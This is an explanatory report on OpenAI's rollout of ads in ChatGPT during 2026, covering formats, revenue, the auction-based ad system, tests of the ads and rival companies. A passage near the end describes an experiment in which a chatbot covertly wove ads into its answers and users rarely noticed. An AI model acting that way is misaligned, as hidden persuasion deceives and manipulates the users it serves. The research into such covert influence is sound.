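Anthropic publicly promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads and made a Super Bowl commercial about the promise, with the line "Ads are coming to AI, but not to Claude." According to Lichtenberg (2026), the commercial irritated Altman, and the marketing professor Scott Galloway called it a "seminal moment" in the competition between AI companies. Galloway thought it worked because it was funny and reflected the fact that many people use chatbots for something like therapy. An ad is more jarring in that kind of conversation than beside a recipe.

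OpenAI's rule on sensitive contexts was supposed to prevent such ads. But a conversation can become personal partway through, as when a question about dinner turns into one about a marriage, and a filter would have to detect the change before an ad appeared.

Pixel Envy admired Anthropic's ads but doubted that its commitment to keep ads out of Claude would last, and guessed that the company would eventually put ads in some product, if not Claude. The cost of that promise depends on how many people use Claude without paying, and it would be far higher for a company with hundreds of millions of free users.

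Two days before OpenAI announced its ads, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, Goldman reported. OpenAI had used almost the same words in December 2024, about thirteen months before its own announcement, so such statements are weak evidence of what a company will do. Olson wrote that same week that Google was preparing to run ads in its chatbot. Google could also wait, because its search engine already showed ads to many of the same people, including in AI Mode.

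The most detailed objection came from Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who resigned and explained why in an essay that DT Next reprinted. She did not think advertising was immoral in itself, and she expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's rules. But she worried about later versions, because the company was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules."

Hitzig's example was Facebook, which promised in its early years that users would control their data and be able to vote on policy changes. It later abolished the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission found that some privacy changes it had presented as giving people more control had made private information public. Hitzig blamed gradual pressure from an ad business that rewarded engagement. OpenAI's principles forbade it to increase engagement solely for ad revenue, but she suspected that this principle was already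 eroding.

Hitzig thought ChatGPT had more to exploit than Facebook did. People had told it about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, often because they assumed it had no hidden agenda. She called the result "an archive of human candor." Most had written these things before ChatGPT had ads, and OpenAI could now use past chats to choose which ads to show. Keeping ads out of sensitive contexts doesn't limit what OpenAI may learn from old conversations.

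Other critics also used Facebook as an example. A University of Sydney (2026) article cited the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which political campaigns used data collected for ads, and internal documents showing that Meta knew its platforms harmed teenagers but resisted changes that threatened its ad revenue. These cases show how a company can behave when safety costs it money. They are weaker evidence about how ChatGPT's ads are designed, because much of the harm to teenagers came from feeds built to hold their attention, whereas a chatbot can be useful in a two-minute visit.

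Hitzig's argument depends on OpenAI breaking or weakening its promises. But ChatGPT's answers could go wrong even if OpenAI keeps them, as Google's organic results did although Google never sold them. Companies that practice GEO can put similar pressure on ChatGPT's answers. A kettle maker can buy the sponsored box under an answer and also pay a consultant to get its kettle into the answer itself, but OpenAI's rules cover only the sponsored box.

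## How ChatGPT's ads changed after the launch, and what tests of them found

Herrman thought Rufus had to serve Amazon's dominant product, its store. OpenAI's dominant product was ChatGPT itself, and it had no store or search engine to protect. Between February and November 2026, the company built a fairly conventional online advertising business around ChatGPT.

### Growth, prices and formats

After March 26, OpenAI extended the test from the United States to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic. Ads had reached the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August 11, when OpenAI updated *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By October, they were running in 89 countries.

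On April 21, OpenAI also began selling ads by the click, which Battelle (2026), in *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale*, considered a turning point. An advertiser who pays per click can compare a dollar spent on ChatGPT with a dollar spent on Google, Instagram or Amazon. If ChatGPT does worse, Battelle wrote, OpenAI "will have no choice but to modify its products." Charging by the click also means that OpenAI, rather than the advertiser, bears the risk that a dull ad gets few clicks.

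In May, OpenAI opened a test version of Ads Manager, a website where businesses can set up their own campaigns (OpenAI, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). Until then, advertisers had bought ads through OpenAI's sales staff, agencies or other partners. By the end of August, most campaigns either were charged by the click or used "outcome-optimized" bidding, in which the system bids to show ads to the people most likely to do what the advertiser wants, such as buy something.

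For advertisers to bid this way, OpenAI has to know who bought something. Advertisers can put its Pixel, a piece of tracking code, on their websites, or send the same information from their own servers. OpenAI promises that advertisers can't see users' chats, but it can learn what users do at the shop afterward.

The ads have become more varied. In October, OpenAI announced a visual ad format that would first appear while ChatGPT is generating an image, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, described this as bringing ads to the processing time between prompts. OpenAI says it labels these ads and keeps them separate from the generated image.

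Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI started testing in September, are a bigger change. Clicking on an ad opens a conversation with a chatbot sponsored by the advertiser, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Someone who clicks on an ad for a meal kit could ask whether it suits a child with a nut allergy. OpenAI's Fidji Simo had suggested ads like this in January. In April, when OpenAI was working on conversational ads with the advertising firm Smartly, The Next Web (2026) warned that such ads could blur the line between commercial and organic content more effectively than anything from Google or Meta.

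### What the business earns

On August 31, the ad business reached a $1 billion annualized run rate, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). A run rate projects recent income over a full year, so this means roughly $83 million a month. The annualized run rate had been $100 million five months earlier. OpenAI reported tens of thousands of advertisers and said that small and medium-sized businesses made up a "material share" of the business.

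ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users at the time, so ads were bringing in less than a dollar a year per user. That average understates the revenue from each ad-supported user, because the billion includes subscribers on ad-free plans and people in countries where ads had not started or had only just started. OpenAI's total revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future*.

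OpenAI's reported targets are far higher. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, put them at $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026 and $100 billion for 2030. Even if OpenAI had earned at August's pace from the first day, it would have made about $560 million by the end of that month. To reach $2.5 billion, it would then have needed more than $1.9 billion in the last four months of the year, nearly six times August's pace.

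The premium rates of the launch didn't last either. In October, The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* described a rush of new products meant to win over advertisers. The same outlet then reported, in *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*, that OpenAI had turned to two companies whose software places ads across many websites. An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different reason for the deals, saying they fit how advertisers already run their campaigns, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels* (2026). Both explanations may be true, but the lower prices and unused space suggest that OpenAI had created more ad space than advertisers wanted to fill. That wouldn't be surprising after an expansion from one country to 89 in about eight months.

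### How the system picks an ad

OpenAI published an account of its ad system on October 21. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarizes the steps. Suppose someone tells ChatGPT that one of their children is vegetarian and, a few messages later, asks for a week of quick dinners.

1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. It uses them to find ads that might match.
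2. A language model trained for this job interprets the chat and nominates candidates. It follows the user's intent over several messages, according to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, so it could take the vegetarian child into account.
3. Separate checks assess whether each candidate is eligible, relevant and likely to get a reaction. Filters apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, control how fast each campaign spends its budget, and remove duplicates.
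4. An auction decides the placement and the price. The language model has no say in either.
5. A last check can block an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late.
6. The ad appears below ChatGPT's reply, with a neutral introduction that a different model has written.

OpenAI calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price," according to *What Is LLM Ad Infrastructure?* (2026), a guide from Lapis, which sells advertising software. The system multiplies each bid by a score for how well the ad fits the conversation. If a vegetarian meal-kit company bids $2 a click and its ad scores 0.9, it beats a supermarket chain that bids $3 with an ad that scores 0.5, by 1.8 to 1.5. In the textbook version of such an auction, the meal-kit company then pays only what it needed to beat the runner-up, about $1.67 a click. An advertiser whose ad fits the conversation poorly has to bid much more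 to win.

The models, services and code behind the ads are separate from those that write the answer. ChatGPT doesn't wait for the ad system, and if that system fails, the answer appears without an ad. If this description is accurate, an advertiser can't get a mention in the answer by winning the auction for the ad below it, which is the crudest way people fear ads will influence answers.

Running ChatGPT's ads and answers on separate software doesn't rule out slower ways for advertising to influence the answers, because OpenAI makes the decisions about both. OpenAI trains the model that writes the answers and decides what counts as a good one. Without connecting the two systems, it could come to prefer answers that keep people on commercial subjects or leave them with a reason to click.

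OpenAI also increasingly influences the wording of the ads. Besides the introductions, a feature from October lets it rewrite headlines, resize images, translate text and change which page an ad leads to, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026). MediaPost expected some advertisers to be uncomfortable with this. Users may also have reason to be uncomfortable, since an ad partly written by OpenAI's models could sound much like the answer above it.

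### Tests of the ads beside answers

For *I Asked ChatGPT 500 Questions*, a Wired reporter spent a week asking the free version of ChatGPT questions in its mobile app, as OpenAI was showing ads to more Americans. The reporter loosely based the questions on what OpenAI says people use ChatGPT for, such as looking up information or getting practical guidance. About one in five questions that opened a new conversation produced an ad. The ads always appeared at the bottom of the answer, matched the general topic and included a button linking to a website.

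The tests covered one person's app during one week, so they can't establish how many ads the average user sees. The reporter called them rough, and OpenAI has changed the system a lot since. The tests do support OpenAI's description of where the ads go. They also allow a rough estimate of revenue. At $10 per thousand ad views and one ad per five conversations, a user would have to start about 500 conversations to bring in $1.

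The matching looked worse in August. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported that ChatGPT was managing to place ads and get clicks at a reasonable rate, "but the problem came after the click." People visited the advertisers' sites but, it seems, mostly didn't do what the advertisers had hoped. This is roughly what one would expect if the ads appeared in conversations that had little to do with the product.

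OpenAI gives advertisers more favorable results. It says one online shop took in three times what it spent on ads over 28 days. According to a measurement firm that works with OpenAI, WeightWatchers paid 15.3 percent less for each new customer than it typically did through search ads. OpenAI chose which examples to publish, though, and a shop can still lose money on a threefold return. If it spends $100 on ads, takes in $300 and keeps 30 percent of each sale before advertising costs, it makes $90, which is $10 less than it spent on the ads.

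The measurements also tend to include purchases that people would have made without the ad. A better method is to show ads in some regions and not in others, then compare sales. OpenAI says it is exploring such experiments with outside firms, one of which has reported a statistically significant increase in sales for a wellness brand called Dose. That result and MediaPost's can both be right, since a system that works for one brand may do badly for many others.

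None of this evidence settles whether the ads affect the answers. The Wired test recorded where the ads appeared, and the advertisers' figures cover what people did after clicking. If anything, the irrelevance of the ads is slight evidence that they don't affect the answers, because a chatbot steering people toward its advertisers would presumably send them visitors readier to buy. But poor results after the click create the pressure that Battelle predicted in April. OpenAI can respond by matching ads better, or by giving them more space and a more persuasive form. Sponsored Agents, announced a month after the MediaPost article, could do either.

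Free users can turn ads off in return for fewer messages, so a researcher could run a more direct test by asking the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads and counting how often each advertiser's products come up. Each question would need to be asked many times because the answers vary. This test would miss any bias built into the model itself, because both groups of accounts would share it. To find that kind of bias, the researcher would have to track how often ChatGPT recommended a brand before and after the brand started buying ads, and compare it with similar brands that bought none.

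### Ads inside answers

OpenAI doesn't sell ads inside ChatGPT's answers, but two researchers with ties to the University of Michigan tested what would happen if a company did. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes their experiment with a chatbot that worked ads into its replies. Their main conclusion was that people probably wouldn't notice the ads. Many participants also said that the chatbot had influenced their decisions.

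People's own accounts of their decisions are weak evidence of how much the ads influenced those decisions, and a record of what they chose would be more convincing. The finding about noticing ads matters more here. It suggests that users can't tell whether ChatGPT's answers contain hidden ads, though it isn't evidence that the answers do or don't. Some people were sure they had seen paid placements in ChatGPT before it had any ads, and if Tang and Shin are right, others could read real ones without suspecting anything.

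This also weakens part of OpenAI's defense. Its main reply to critics is that ads do not influence answers, and it supports this with its own measurements. In March, OpenAI said that the ads had not affected trust and that few users dismissed them. At the end of August, it said that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience "have remained strong." These measurements are good evidence that labeled ads below the answer don't drive people away. But they can't show that the answers are unbiased, because users who don't notice a bias will keep trusting the chatbot.

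OpenAI is developing pilots with DoubleVerify and IAS, two outside firms that check for advertisers whether an ad appears beside content that suits the brand. It has also given some advertisers a way to keep their ads away from conversations containing certain phrases. An airline may soon be able to learn whether its ad ran next to a chat about a plane crash, but users have no comparable way to check whether the answer was fair to the airline's competitors.

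A MediaPost columnist defended the ads that OpenAI actually sells, calling them "rather benign and subtle" and much like paid search ads. The columnist guessed that most people's parents, if asked about the ads in ChatGPT, would say "What ads?" This was meant as reassurance, though the columnist allowed that it might be temporary. But if people don't recognize a labeled box as an ad, the label does little to inform them.

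### Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

Google, which already showed ads in AI Mode, had no plans in January to put any in its Gemini app. By September, The Media Online's *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots* (2026) had named both Gemini and ChatGPT as chatbots that advertising was moving into. The marketing researchers who wrote it warned that sponsored conversations could affect the answers and people's trust in them. Google has more to lose than OpenAI if people stop seeing search ads. Its shares fell more than 12 percent in one day in late October, and Battelle took this as a sign that investors now saw its core business as vulnerable to chatbots that answer questions directly.

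Microsoft's Copilot had ads before ChatGPT did. Sherwood News reported that Anthropic was still resisting advertising in the spring. Emerging Europe's *Ads infinitum* suggested that Anthropic might instead turn to agents that buy things for their users, the business OpenAI had tried with Instant Checkout and dropped in March. That would keep Claude free of ads, though Anthropic might still take money from sellers.

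### Does an ad business still fit?

In June, the Financial Times quoted a senior OpenAI executive as saying that "chat is dead." The company planned to replace the chat box with a "super app" built around a personal agent that would carry out tasks for its user. In *Wait, Chat Is Dead?*, Battelle (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had forecast $100 billion in ad revenue only two months earlier, and that those ads were supposed to run in chat. In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, a version of the app for office tasks that made chat less prominent. In *Again, What About the AI Ads?* (2026), Battelle wrote that anyone thinking of investing in OpenAI's ads would want an answer to that question. He noted that ChatGPT was still purely a chat app on phones, and thought the ad business might end up there.

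OpenAI's ad business has so far kept growing despite the company's turn to work tools. OpenAI announced the $1 billion run rate seven weeks after it launched ChatGPT Work, and businesses can now create ads by writing prompts in that product. OpenAI can still show ads on phones to hundreds of millions of people who will never pay for an office tool.

The $100 billion forecast is much harder to reconcile with it. That forecast works out to about $83 a year for each of the 1.2 billion people who were using ChatGPT each week in October, close to the $96 that a year of Go costs. At a $10 CPM, each of them would have to see about 23 ads a day. Higher ad prices or more users would lower that number, but OpenAI has been cutting its ad prices.

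Agents would make it even harder to keep ads separate from answers. Amazon's ads lose value when a shopper sends a bot that doesn't browse, and OpenAI would have the same problem with its own agent. Someone who asks for dinner ideas may look at the ad below the answer, but would have no occasion to if an agent had already ordered the groceries. To reach that customer, a food company would have to pay to influence what the agent buys, so its advertising would no longer be separate from the answer.
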